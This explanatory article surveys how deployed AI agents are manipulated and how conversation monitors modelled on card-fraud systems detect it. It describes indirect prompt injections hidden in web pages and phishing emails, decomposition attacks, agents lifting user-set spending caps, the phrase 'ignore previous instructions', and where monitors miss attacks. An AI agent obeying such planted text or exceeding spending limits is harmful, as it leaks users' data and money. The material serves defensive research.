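# Detecting manipulation campaigns against deployed AI agents as attackers adapt

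## Manipulation of AI agents and the comparison with card fraud

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by reading and sending mail, opening web pages, running code or making payments. Much of the text it works with comes from other people, some of whom try to steer it. A manipulation attempt is any input meant to make an agent act against the wishes of its user or of its operator, the business that runs it. A manipulation campaign is a group of many attempts that share an author, template or goal and appear across different conversations, accounts or web pages.

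Companies that run agents can watch for both with a conversation monitor, a separate system that scores the whole interaction so far, including tool calls, and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Banks monitor card payments in a similar way. They have spent decades finding a few thefts among many honest purchases while thieves change their methods, and their work is probably the closest long-running precedent for monitoring agents.

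### Two cases from 2026

The first case comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the research team at the security company Zscaler. Mascellino (2026) covered it in Infosecurity Magazine on 6 July under the same title. An attacker set up a website that posed as the manual for a Python library called requests-secure-v2 and packed it with search keywords, so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it near the top of the results. Human visitors saw plausible developer documentation. In text placed far off the left edge of the screen, the attacker told any agent reading the page that buying a $3 developer key would clear a licence error. The attacker repeated the claim in the page's structured metadata, a machine-readable block meant for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary page text. The agent could pay by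 card or send about 0.0012 ether to a fixed wallet, and a script on the page then produced a fake key.

Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools, gave it no spending limit and no real money, and ran it against the site with 26 language models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two of Google's Gemini. All four models now have successors. It is unclear whether any agent in ordinary use has paid. The wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects the attacker had used the wallet in earlier schemes.

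The second case is a phishing email analysed by the security firm Barracuda and described in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). The email targeted the recipient with a password-protected attachment, giving the password in the body of the message, and targeted the recipient's AI assistant with hidden text that could lead it to present the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. In a related example, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority action: change a vendor's payment details. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) points out that the employee then receives the fraudulent request as a recommendation from a trusted tool. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

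### How the attacks work

Both cases exploit the way an agent takes in text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break an agent's work into a loop:

1. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user.
2. It may fetch documents from a database.
3. It may reason about what to do next.
4. It writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its parameters.
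5. The software around the model executes the call.
6. The result goes into the agent's working memory, and the loop starts again.

The prompts in step 1 normally deserve trust, but the results in step 6 do not, because anyone may have written the web page or email that the tool returned. Both go into the same memory, separated only by text markers, and the model processes them as one continuous sequence. Hostile text in a result can therefore pass for an instruction from the user or the developer.

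Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. It is direct when the user types the hostile instructions, and indirect when an outsider plants them in content that the agent will read, as in both cases above.

Two other techniques need no planted text and spread over several turns of a conversation. One is gradual escalation, in which the user opens with harmless requests and pushes a little further each time, so that each request looks like a small extension of what the agent has already done. The other is the decomposition attack, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines as a sequence of sub-requests that together accomplish a harmful goal although none of them does so alone. The attacks in the paper's collection have between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven. The difference between the two techniques matters for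 monitoring because an escalating conversation usually ends in a request that looks bad by itself, while a decomposed one need not contain any such request.

### The agent as victim and the agent as tool

The user is a victim of an indirect injection, and in a sense so is the agent. In a decomposition attack, the user is the attacker and uses the agent as a tool. Direct injection is mostly similar to decomposition, since the person typing is trying to get around the operator's rules.

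Research on monitors often calls all of this "misuse". Pramod and colleagues note that earlier evaluations treated decomposition and injection separately. Their benchmark includes both, and their results suggest that how well a monitor detects one is a poor guide to how well it detects the other. One of their monitors read the entire conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks as a whole. Given a harmful and a harmless transcript, it scored the harmful one higher about 96 percent of the time for decomposition attacks but only 52 percent of the time for injections, barely better than chance. When they asked the same model to judge the agent's current action instead, the figures were 95 percent for decomposition attacks and 98.5 percent for injections.

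The benchmark's composition probably explains part of this. Its harmless injection transcripts also contain the hostile text, but the agent refuses to follow it. Alarming words therefore give a monitor little help in telling harmless injection transcripts from harmful ones, though it can still separate them by watching what the agent does.

The right response also depends on who the attacker is. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the platform should stop the agent and tell the user. If the user is the attacker, telling them reveals that the attack has been detected.

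### What makes a set of attempts a campaign

Zscaler traced the fake Python manual to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linking to a similar site with hidden instructions. The sites' subjects ranged from restaurant bookings to visa applications and limited-edition trainers. An agent that visited one of these pages would have seen a single odd request for money, and only somebody who compared the pages could tell that they had a common author.

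A shared template is the more common clue. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan internet-facing machines, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions. With variable parts such as numbers removed, the instructions fell into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95 percent of the total. This is encouraging for catching campaigns, but the figure probably overstates how much attackers reuse templates. The candidates came from a search for 3,963 known phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which picks up stock wording far more easily than original wording.

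A shared template also does not prove a shared author. One template in the collection, which asks the model to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 separate hosts. This could be one operator with many machines, or people copying the template from each other. Another template accounts for 1,463 injections on just two hosts, which looks like the work of one or two site owners or of many contributors to the same platform.

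### Measuring a monitor

Suppose that a platform handles 1,000 conversations, that 20 of them contain a manipulation attempt, and that its monitor sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation attempt | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 16 out of 65, or about 25 percent. So even though the monitor catches most attacks and flags few harmless conversations, reviewers still get about three false alarms for every real attack, and the ratio gets worse when attacks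 are rarer than the one in fifty in this example.

The threshold is the score at which the monitor raises an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. At such a threshold, the same monitor might flag 12 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless conversations. Reviewers would then have 22 alerts to read instead of 65, and more than half would be real attacks, but the detection rate would fall to 60 percent. Because the same monitor can produce such different results, a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at thresholds that flag at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts. On the platform above, that limit would allow 98 false alarms.

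### How a card-fraud system works

Banks came to use a layered design. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers, the first two of which act within milliseconds, before the bank authorises the payment. In the first, the terminal queries a server at the card issuer to check the PIN, the number of attempts, the status of the card, the balance and the spending limit. The second consists of blocking rules, which are if-then statements written by investigators, for example to refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. These rules use only the information in the payment request, not the cardholder's history. They have to be very precise because they stop a purchase outright. The bank then authorises any payment that passes both layers.

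The system then adds the cardholder's average spending, the number of payments that day and the places of earlier purchases to the record. The third and fourth layers use this fuller record. The third consists of scoring rules, which are again if-then statements written by experts, but they give a score instead of a verdict. In the handbook's example, a payment made less than an hour after another one on a different continent scores 0.95. The fourth layer is a statistical model that learns from labelled transactions and estimates the probability of fraud. It can detect combinations of signs that no investigator has thought of.

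Investigators are the last layer. They review alerts, call cardholders, and label each transaction as genuine or fraudulent, and the model learns from those labels. They block a compromised card at once and usually check its other recent payments, so a single alert can produce several labels. They can check only a few alerts a day, and the handbook warns that they may start to ignore alerts if too many are false. When a transaction scores very high, some newer systems skip the investigator and ask the cardholder by text message.

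When fraud gets past every layer, the bank still learns about it, though late, when the cardholder finds a strange charge on the statement and disputes it. The bank can then reverse the payment through a procedure called a chargeback, and the case closes when the bank and the merchant have settled who bears the loss.

Most of these parts have a counterpart on a platform that runs agents.

| Card system | Agent platform | How well they match |
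|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Tool call or turn of conversation | Well for payments, loosely for text |
| Card or account | Conversation, or the user's account | Partly: one account holds many conversations |
| Terminal checks and blocking rules | Spending caps, permissions, human approval of payments | Well, if they sit outside the agent |
| Spending history | Earlier turns and earlier conversations | Partly: the user's history does not describe an outside attacker |
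| Scoring rules and model | Conversation monitor | Well in function |
| Investigator | Human reviewer | Well |
| Call to the cardholder | Question to the user | Only if the user is the victim |
| Blocking the card | Halting the agent or suspending the account | Well for a hostile user, poorly for a planted page |
| Chargeback | No clear equivalent | |

A spending cap that the agent itself can lift offers much less protection than a card limit. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten frontier models bypassed policies set by users to lift spending caps. A card's issuer controls its limit, so a thief who fools the cardholder does not raise it.

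### Where the comparison fails

A card payment is a short record with fixed fields such as amount, merchant, time and place, and a thief who wants money has to produce such a record. An injection, however, can use any wording in any language. Barracuda found attackers hiding instructions in encoded data and zero-width characters, and 14 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed use automated search to find wording that works. The harm can also be done through text alone. In a second campaign that Zscaler documented, the attacker ran a look-alike of the cryptocurrency service DeBank and used hidden instructions to make models name the fake as the authoritative site, which can succeed without any payment in the conversation. The comparison with card fraud holds better when the agent does act, because a payment call again has an amount and a recipient.

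**Nothing automatically prompts victims to report a hijacked agent.** Cardholders can spot fraud on their statements, but the user of a hijacked agent may see no sign of it. About 70 percent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, and a $3 charge for a developer key looks like an ordinary expense. If the agent leaks data, there is no charge to dispute.

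Even when money has been stolen, the customer's dispute may fail. *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that draws on a TechCrunch story, lists six large US banks that have moved to limit their responsibility when customers let outside agents handle their accounts. Citi, for example, may treat a theft as authorised if the agent exposed the customer's login details. It is unsettled whether such terms can override Regulation E, the federal rule that protects consumers against certain unauthorised transfers. Customers who expect no refund have less reason to report a theft, and nobody collects a label for a theft that goes unreported.

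**The attacker may not be a customer.** A card thief has to use the card, so the theft appears in the account's activity and blocking the card ends it. An attacker who uses a poisoned web page doesn't need an account on the agent platform. The conversation belongs to an honest user with an honest history, and suspending that user leaves the page up, where other agents can still read it.

The author of an injection need not be a criminal either. Site operators placed about 81 percent of the injections in the part of the collection that Khodayari and colleagues use to estimate prevalence. Many injections were defensive. Across the whole collection, 4,093 were meant to restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors, with some overlap between categories. Large companies also inject prompts. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud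 Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts to obtain local data and operating instructions as part of its anti-abuse measures, and says it will stop.

A bank can usually tell whether a payment was fraudulent by finding out whether the cardholder made it. With prompts like these, a reviewer has to judge whether the user would have objected to an instruction the user never saw, and two careful reviewers could well disagree.

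## How a conversation is turned into a risk score

A conversation monitor has to reduce a growing record of messages, tool calls and results to a single number after every turn. Fraud departments have the same problem with purchases and phone calls. They usually summarise the activity so far as a fixed list of numbers, known as features, and then use a formula or a statistical model to turn the list into a score. Much depends on the summary, because a conventional tree-based model without one can analyse only the current transaction, as *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020) notes.

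### Profiles of individual customers

In the 1990s, American mobile phones broadcast their identification numbers unencrypted. Thieves picked up the numbers with fairly cheap equipment, programmed them into other phones and made calls at the owners' expense. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997), Fawcett and Provost describe a system they built at the phone company NYNEX to detect this fraud.

They first tried to classify single calls, which didn't work. A call from Brooklyn is normal for somebody who lives there and odd for a subscriber in Boston. Even one person's calls vary a lot, so any classifier that caught a useful share of the defrauded accounts also raised too many false alarms. In their hypothetical example, a company has half its subscribers in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves always use a stolen number in the other city. A call's origin then gives no information about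 fraud in the pooled call records, but it is nearly decisive once you know which city the account's subscriber lives in.

Their system, DC-1, therefore compares each account with its own past:

1. It searches each defrauded account for rules that separate the thief's calls from the owner's, such as "placed at night from the Bronx".
2. It keeps the rules that recur across many accounts. In their data, 3,630 candidate rules shrank to 99.
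3. For each rule, it measures how much matching calling the owner does during thirty days free of fraud. This is the profile.
4. It then takes each later day of calls and measures how far the day is above the profile.
5. It weights these measurements, adds them up and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold.

To illustrate step 4, suppose a subscriber averages five minutes of night calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A day with 15 such minutes scores (15 − 5) / 2 = 5, or five standard deviations above average. A day with three minutes scores zero, because only an excess counts. For a subscriber who averages 20 minutes, 15 minutes would also score zero.

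Fawcett and Provost tested the system on sets of 5,000 account-days, a fifth of them fraudulent. They assigned a cost of $5 to each false alarm and 40 cents to each minute of missed fraud.

| Detector | Days classified correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls, or calls too far apart to travel between | 82% | $17,578 |
| Rules learned from pooled calls, then profiled | 88% | $8,611 |
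| Sudden jumps in total use | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |

The check for overlapping or impossibly distant calls was nearly always right when it flagged fraud, but most days with fraud contained no such calls. Hard rules for agents probably have the same weakness. The pooled rules did worse than DC-1 even though Fawcett and Provost gave them profiles too, which suggests that deriving the rules themselves from comparisons within an account helps.

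A platform could profile its users in this way, recording which tools each user's agent normally calls, whom it writes to and how much it spends. If an outside attacker hijacked the agent, its actions would still differ from that record, because the agent acts through the user's account. But the method needs fairly regular behaviour and a period without attacks to learn from. New users have no history, and the history of someone who uses an agent for a different job every day predicts very little.

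*Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999) named the general task of watching many streams of behaviour for changes that call for action. Provost (2001), in slides with the same title, lists intrusion detection, network faults and insider trading as further examples, and explains how judging alarms differs from ordinary classification. An early alarm is worth more than a late one, several alarms about the same incident don't each have full value, and false alarms should be counted per unit of time. These points also apply to agents. An alarm after the agent has mailed out a customer list is worth much less than one before, and a monitor that scores every turn of a harmless ten-turn conversation has ten chances to raise a false alarm.

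Waiting makes the judgement easier, though. In a comment published with Bolton and Hand's review *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002), Provost observes that evidence builds up over time while the value of detection falls.

### Totals over time windows

*Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) reports that most studies use some version of three features: the time since the last payment, the number of payments in a recent period and the total amount spent in that period. The time since the last payment is useful because frauds tend to come in bursts.

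How useful a count is depends on which events it includes. A feature that counts a cardholder's payments in the last 24 hours at one particular shop will be zero for almost everybody. Another feature might count the cardholder's payments over the same period at whichever shop the current payment is going to. Similarly, for an agent, a detector could count all the emails it has sent today or only its earlier emails to the current recipient. The second count is likely to be more useful for detecting data theft, because the agent will usually not have emailed the thief's address before.

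The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* computes totals for each payment terminal as well as for each customer. The terminal figures cover 1, 7 and 30 days and include the average number of frauds there. It calculates them with a seven-day delay because recent frauds may not have been discovered yet. Defenders could keep a similar record for each web domain that agents visit.

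Totals other than fraud counts like these need no labels, so a platform can compute them from its first day. Choosing the length of the window is difficult. Three emails to strangers within an hour stand out in an hourly count but not in a monthly one, but hourly counts also fluctuate for harmless reasons. Lucas and Jurgovsky found no consensus on the right length, and researchers mostly use rules of thumb. For agents, it is also unclear whether the window should be measured in time, since an agent may make ten tool calls in a minute and then wait a day for its user.

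### Comparison with similar accounts

A personal profile raises false alarms when many people change their behaviour together, for example by spending more before a holiday. Peer group analysis deals with this by comparing an account with others that have behaved like it in the past, so the account doesn't stand out if the whole group spends more.

Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, tried this on about 4,000 busy card accounts, using three months without fraud to find each account's peers and a fourth month, in which thieves defrauded 6 percent of the accounts, as the test. Every night they summarised an account's last seven days as three numbers: the average payment, the number of payments and how widely the payments were spread over types of merchant. They then measured how far the account was from the average of its 100 closest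 active peers, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

Here y stands for the account's three numbers, μ for the peers' averages, and C for the covariance matrix, which describes how much the peers vary and which of their numbers tend to move together. With one number instead of three, the formula would amount to counting standard deviations from the mean. The method found frauds on accounts that looked unusual compared with their peers but not compared with the whole population.

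Not every account has peers that follow it closely, so Weston and colleagues propose measuring how closely they do before relying on the method. Fraud among the peers also distorts what counts as normal. To reduce this distortion, the researchers use only the 75 percent of a group's members that are closest to their own peers that day.

That second problem is worrying when the goal is to detect manipulation campaigns. Suppose a company's recruiters all use agents to read applications, and an attacker sends the same poisoned CV to most of them. Their agents will start misbehaving in the same way in the same week, and peer comparison will treat the behaviour as normal. Dropping a quarter of the group won't help if the campaign has reached more than half of it.

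### Resemblance to past attacks and departure from normal

There are two ways to turn a list of features into a score. Supervised classification trains a model on past cases labelled as attacks or harmless, and scores new cases by how much they resemble the attacks. Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and scores new cases by how far they depart from it, without using any examples of attacks.

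According to Bolton and Hand, the main weakness of supervised methods is that they need reliable labels for both kinds of case and can detect only types of fraud that have occurred before. In agent monitoring, labelled attacks are few and new techniques appear all the time, so anomaly detection is tempting. *AI Approaches to Fraud Detection and Risk Management* (Fawcett, Haimowitz and colleagues, 1998) describes three projects that modelled legitimate behaviour for similar reasons: examples of misuse might be scarce, and any collection of them was unlikely to be complete.

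Anomaly detection raises more false alarms than a supervised method. In another comment on Bolton and Hand's review, the statistician Leo Breiman explains why by picturing a customer's honest weeks as a fuzzy ball in many-dimensional space. Anomaly detection draws a boundary around the ball and flags everything outside it. A supervised method also has a second ball, made of fraudulent weeks, and flags a new week only if it is sufficiently more likely to belong to that ball than to the first. An unusual but honest week can fall well outside the first ball without being near the second, so anomaly detection flags it when a supervised method may not.

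Harmless behaviour varies widely for agents. One user has an agent reconcile invoices, another has it debug a server, and a third asks it to write a crime novel that includes a convincing phishing email. The same person may do all three in a week. A flag for "website never visited before" might be informative for someone's card payments, but an agent doing research would trigger it almost constantly.

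Adding features makes this worse. Suppose a monitor tracks 40 features and treats a conversation as unusual if any one of them is in the most extreme 1 percent for harmless conversations. If the features were independent, 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about a third, of harmless conversations would look unusual. Real features overlap, which lowers the share, but it usually stays well above the 1 percent that a single feature would produce.

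Attacks can also look entirely normal, as the $3 developer key and the separate steps of a decomposition attack do.

DC-1 offers a sensible compromise. It uses labelled fraud to choose which changes to watch, measures how unusual each account is in those respects only, and then uses the labels again to weight the results. This keeps false alarms down, but the method misses attacks that change something it doesn't watch.

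A high score is a reason to look more closely. Bolton and Hand stress that statistics alone can seldom prove fraud. They recommend expensive investigation for the highest scores and cheap observation for those somewhat lower.

### The same design for agents

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to agents in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*. Their detector runs after the language model proposes an action and before the agent executes it, much as a card issuer checks a payment before authorising it.

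They write the conversation up to turn t as S_1:t. Each turn in it has two parts: what the model could read, including any web page or file that had entered its memory, and what the agent then did. The risk score is

r_t = f(g(S_1:t))

The function g turns the conversation so far into 42 features. The function f uses them to estimate the probability that the conversation is an attack. The features fall into five groups.

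| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 11 | Length, suspicious keywords, attempts to override earlier instructions |
| Session | 8 | Retries, refused or failed actions, drift in meaning, variety of tools |
| Tool | 6 | Which of five tools the agent wants to use, and whether it fits the request |
| Context | 6 | Untrusted content, suspicious patterns in it, sensitive resources |
| Fraud-style | 11 | Accumulated risk, bursts, novelty, reads followed by sends |

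The fraud-style group borrows most directly from payments:

- **Cumulative tool risk** is a running total in which riskier tools count for more. Related features record how much it rose in the latest turn and whether it has been rising steadily.
- **The burst score** is the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool. It corresponds to several card payments in quick succession.
- **Novelty flags** mark an email recipient or file path that is missing from a reference list, much as a bank flags a login from a new device.
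- **The gap between read and send** counts the turns between the first time the agent reads something sensitive and a later message to an outside address.

A bank's novelty flag checks whether this customer has used the device before, whereas Yu and colleagues' flags use a reference list built from the harmless conversations in their training data. A user who writes to the same accountant every month would therefore set off the flag each time if the accountant's address was not in that data. The detector uses totals over recent turns and supervised classification, but no personal profile or comparison with peers.

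The function f is an XGBoost model. XGBoost is a widely used program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. This model has 180 trees, each with at most four levels of questions. The system then compares the risk score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the agent goes ahead. If it is between the two, the system restricts the agent, for example by switching off powerful tools or asking the user to confirm. If it is at or above the higher threshold, the system blocks the action and logs it.

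### A worked example

The following conversation and all its numbers are invented, and a simple formula stands in for the 180 trees. A small firm asks its agent to compare two bookkeeping packages. The second vendor's page contains hidden instructions for agents to file a "compatibility report" by emailing the firm's client list to a support address.

Opening a web page adds 1 point of tool risk, and reading a sensitive file or emailing an outside address adds 5. The formula starts at −4 and adds:

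- 0.2 for each point of cumulative tool risk
- twice the burst score
- 1 if the file path or recipient is new
- 2 if the agent is sending something outside after a sensitive read

The standard logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−total), turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Turn | Proposed action | Tool risk so far | Burst score | New path or recipient | Send after read | Total | Score | Decision |
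|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open first vendor's page | 1 | 0 | No | No | −3.8 | 0.02 | Allow |
| 2 | Open second vendor's page | 2 | 0 | No | No | −3.6 | 0.03 | Allow |
| 3 | Read the client list | 7 | 1/3 | Yes | No | −0.9 | 0.28 | Restrict |
| 4 | Email the list to the support address | 12 | 2/3 | Yes | Yes | 2.7 | 0.94 | Block |

The score barely moves at turn 2, when the hostile text arrives, because the detector runs before the agent opens the page. When the stakes are high, Yu and colleagues suggest running the detector again after new content comes in. At turn 3 the agent has to ask for permission, and a user who wanted a software comparison will probably wonder why it needs the client list. If the user agrees without reading the question, the block at turn 4 still stops the email.

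Suppose the same user asks the agent to check two pages of tax rules, open the client list and send it to a newly hired accountant. Every number in the table stays the same, so the system blocks a legitimate request. The two conversations differ in whether the action fits what the user asked for. Yu and colleagues include a flag for a mismatch between the tool and the task, but they don't explain how a live system would detect one. Doing this well requires understanding the request, which takes the computation that a small, fast model is meant to avoid.

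### What the test found

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 conversations from templates and used 60 percent for training, 20 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing. The test set had 1,200 harmless conversations and 1,200 attacks, which they scored after each turn, giving about 6,000 partial conversations. There were four attack families:

- reading a sensitive file and then emailing it out
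- the same after some harmless web browsing
- a steady climb from low-risk to high-risk tools
- several sensitive reads in a row followed by one email

The detector was compared with a keyword filter and two classifiers built on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters that turned the text into numbers. One classifier used only the current turn, and the other used the last three. AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

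| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language model, current turn | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 43 ms |
| Language model, last three turns | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% | 43 ms |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The detector can stop 92 percent of attacks despite a recall of 0.66 because recall here is measured on partial conversations. Yu and colleagues count every part of an attack as hostile, including an opening turn that looks harmless. Missing that turn lowers recall, but the detector can still stop the attack by catching a later turn in time. The 92 percent is the better guide to how much harm the detector would prevent on this data.

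The new detector's advantage over the three-turn classifier is smaller than it looks. The precision and recall figures imply that it raised roughly ten times as many false alarms on the shared test set, so some of its extra recall must come from a looser threshold for flagging. On AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, it leads by 0.97 to 0.94. Its precision of 0.90 was measured on a test set in which half the conversations were attacks, and would be much lower in ordinary traffic.

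The most surprising result is that the keyword filter, a list of suspicious words applied to one turn at a time, stopped 68 percent of the attacks without a false alarm. Yu and colleagues say they spread the signs of attack over several turns so that a classifier reading one turn at a time could not find them. The filter succeeded partly by spotting the names of sensitive files, but a real attacker could rename the file or refer to it indirectly.

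Speed is a clearer advantage. The detector needs 4.6 milliseconds on one thread of an ordinary processor, while the language-model classifiers need 43 on a graphics card. But a check on an agent can take longer than a check on a card payment. Yu and colleagues put 4.6 milliseconds at 0.6 percent of the time budget for the agent's planning, which implies a budget of about three-quarters of a second per step. A user would hardly notice another 43 milliseconds. The detector's speed would mainly save money for a platform that wants to check every action of every agent.

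### Which features did the work

Yu and colleagues also ran an ablation, retraining the detector with parts missing to see what each part contributes. They tried each feature group alone, then all the groups except one. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Group | F1, group alone | Attacks stopped, group alone | F1, group removed | Attacks stopped, group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
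| Prompt | 0.57 | 62% | 0.75 | 87% |
| Session | 0.74 | 86% | 0.65 | 86% |
| Tool | 0.00 | 0% | 0.77 | 95% |
| Context | 0.27 | 33% | 0.82 | 97% |
| Fraud-style | 0.76 | 87% | 0.68 | 76% |
| All 42 features | 0.81 | 94% | | |

The fraud-style features do nearly as well alone as the full set, and removing them lets through more attacks than removing any other group. Yu and colleagues conclude that this group dominates, but the session features matter nearly as much. Removing the session features lowers F1 to 0.65, which is lower than the score without the fraud-style features. Both groups summarise what happened over several turns, so it is safer to conclude that the detector benefits from conversation history in either form.

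Small differences in the table mean little, because the full detector has an F1 of 0.81 here but 0.76 in the main comparison, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the gap.

Removing the context features, which are meant to catch hostile instructions in web pages and files, made the detector slightly better. This is probably because the test hardly measures indirect injection, where these features should matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues define their four attack families by the order of the agent's actions, regardless of where the instructions came from. None of the five tools makes payments, so an attack like the fake Python manual could not occur in this data.

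### How far the result carries over

Template-generated conversations are easier to classify than real ones, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot reflect the full diversity of real attacks. Harmless conversations from templates are also much tidier than real ones, which range over topics like invoices, servers and crime novels, and this probably matters just as much for false alarms.

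Yu and colleagues' method is also somewhat circular. They label a conversation as an attack if it ends in unauthorised use of a powerful tool, or if it combines a sensitive read with data leaving for an outside address. One of their features measures the gap between a sensitive read and an external send, so by the last turn of the second kind of attack, it nearly restates the label. Fawcett and Provost had a related problem at NYNEX, where some very strong signs of fraud turned out to be side effects of how the company recorded refunds, so they removed the affected records. In template data, a novelty flag could similarly reveal the label if the attackers' addresses appear only in the attack templates.

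Yu and colleagues split their conversations at random, so their detector was trained on all four of the attack families it was tested on. They report no test with a family left out, which is the most important gap for judging how well a monitor holds up as attacks change. Fawcett and Provost avoided a similar problem by keeping each account entirely in either the training or the test data, because a thief's calls within one episode resemble each other more than they resemble another thief's. They also found that some of the hand-built methods had been developed from data that overlapped the test set. When they enforced a strict separation, the measured performance of those methods fell slightly.

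The drop could be much larger for a new family of attacks. Yu and colleagues designed the burst score to catch staged bursts, the cumulative risk features to catch a steady climb, and the gap feature to catch reads followed by sends, and their test uses those same attacks. Training on three families and testing on the fourth would give a first idea of how well the detector works on a new one, although whoever chose the features would still have known about all four.

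## What tests of conversation monitors have shown

Most tests of monitors measure only whether the monitor flags a hostile conversation at some point. Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the flag came in time to prevent the harm. They compared 17 monitor configurations on their benchmark of decomposition attacks and prompt injections, which has about 6,200 transcripts.

### The benchmark and the harm window

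The decomposition half uses 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of user requests from an earlier dataset. Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, wrote the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' results. The injection half starts from recorded runs in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle email, banking, Slack messages and travel bookings. The researchers cut most runs just after the agent had read the injected text and had Gemma continue them. The agent follows the attacker's instruction in two-thirds of these transcripts and ignores it in the rest. Every injection puts the attacker's request in the same kind of message, presented as coming from the user, so this half covers only one attack family.

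Each monitor gives messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The first flag, t*, is the first message whose score reaches the threshold θ:

t* = min{t : score at t ≥ θ}

Pramod and colleagues then define a harm window for each harmful transcript. It opens at E, the message in which the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes at X, the tool call that carries out the attacker's final goal. A monitor gets credit only if E ≤ t* ≤ X.

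In one 72-message transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and decides to send it to a company's staff at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and moves to email the stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor's first flag counts as on time if it comes from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 14 is too early because the draft has not yet harmed anybody, and one at message 71 is too late.

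Claude Opus 5 chose the message where the window opens in each decomposition transcript. A second model independently labelled 40 of the transcripts and picked the same message in 27. Most disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, which people would probably dispute too.

### High detection rates, poor timing

The table gives results for four monitors that all run on Gemma 4. The detection rates and window scores use thresholds that flag at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

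| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition: AUC | Detected | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Detected | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | Agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation | Intent of all the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation | Agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
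| Quotes selected from the conversation | Agent's suspiciousness | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that judges intent has no usable threshold for injections. It gives the top score, 10, to 63 percent of the harmless transcripts, which also contain the hostile text, so any threshold that flags anything flags at least that share of them. Ready-made safety classifiers have a milder version of this problem. Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for harmful content, has an AUC of 0.91 on decomposition attacks and 0.80 on injections. Its categories describe harmful subjects, and none of them covers an agent that follows instructions its user never gave.

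The last row comes from a monitor that uses one call to the model to pick out suspicious quotes and another to score them without seeing the rest of the text. Selecting text before judging it seems to help elsewhere too. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's attention weights to find the passages that most influenced an action, then uses a second model to check whether those passages contain an injection. This cut the share of successful attacks in AgentDojo from 22 percent to 1 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73 to 71 percent.

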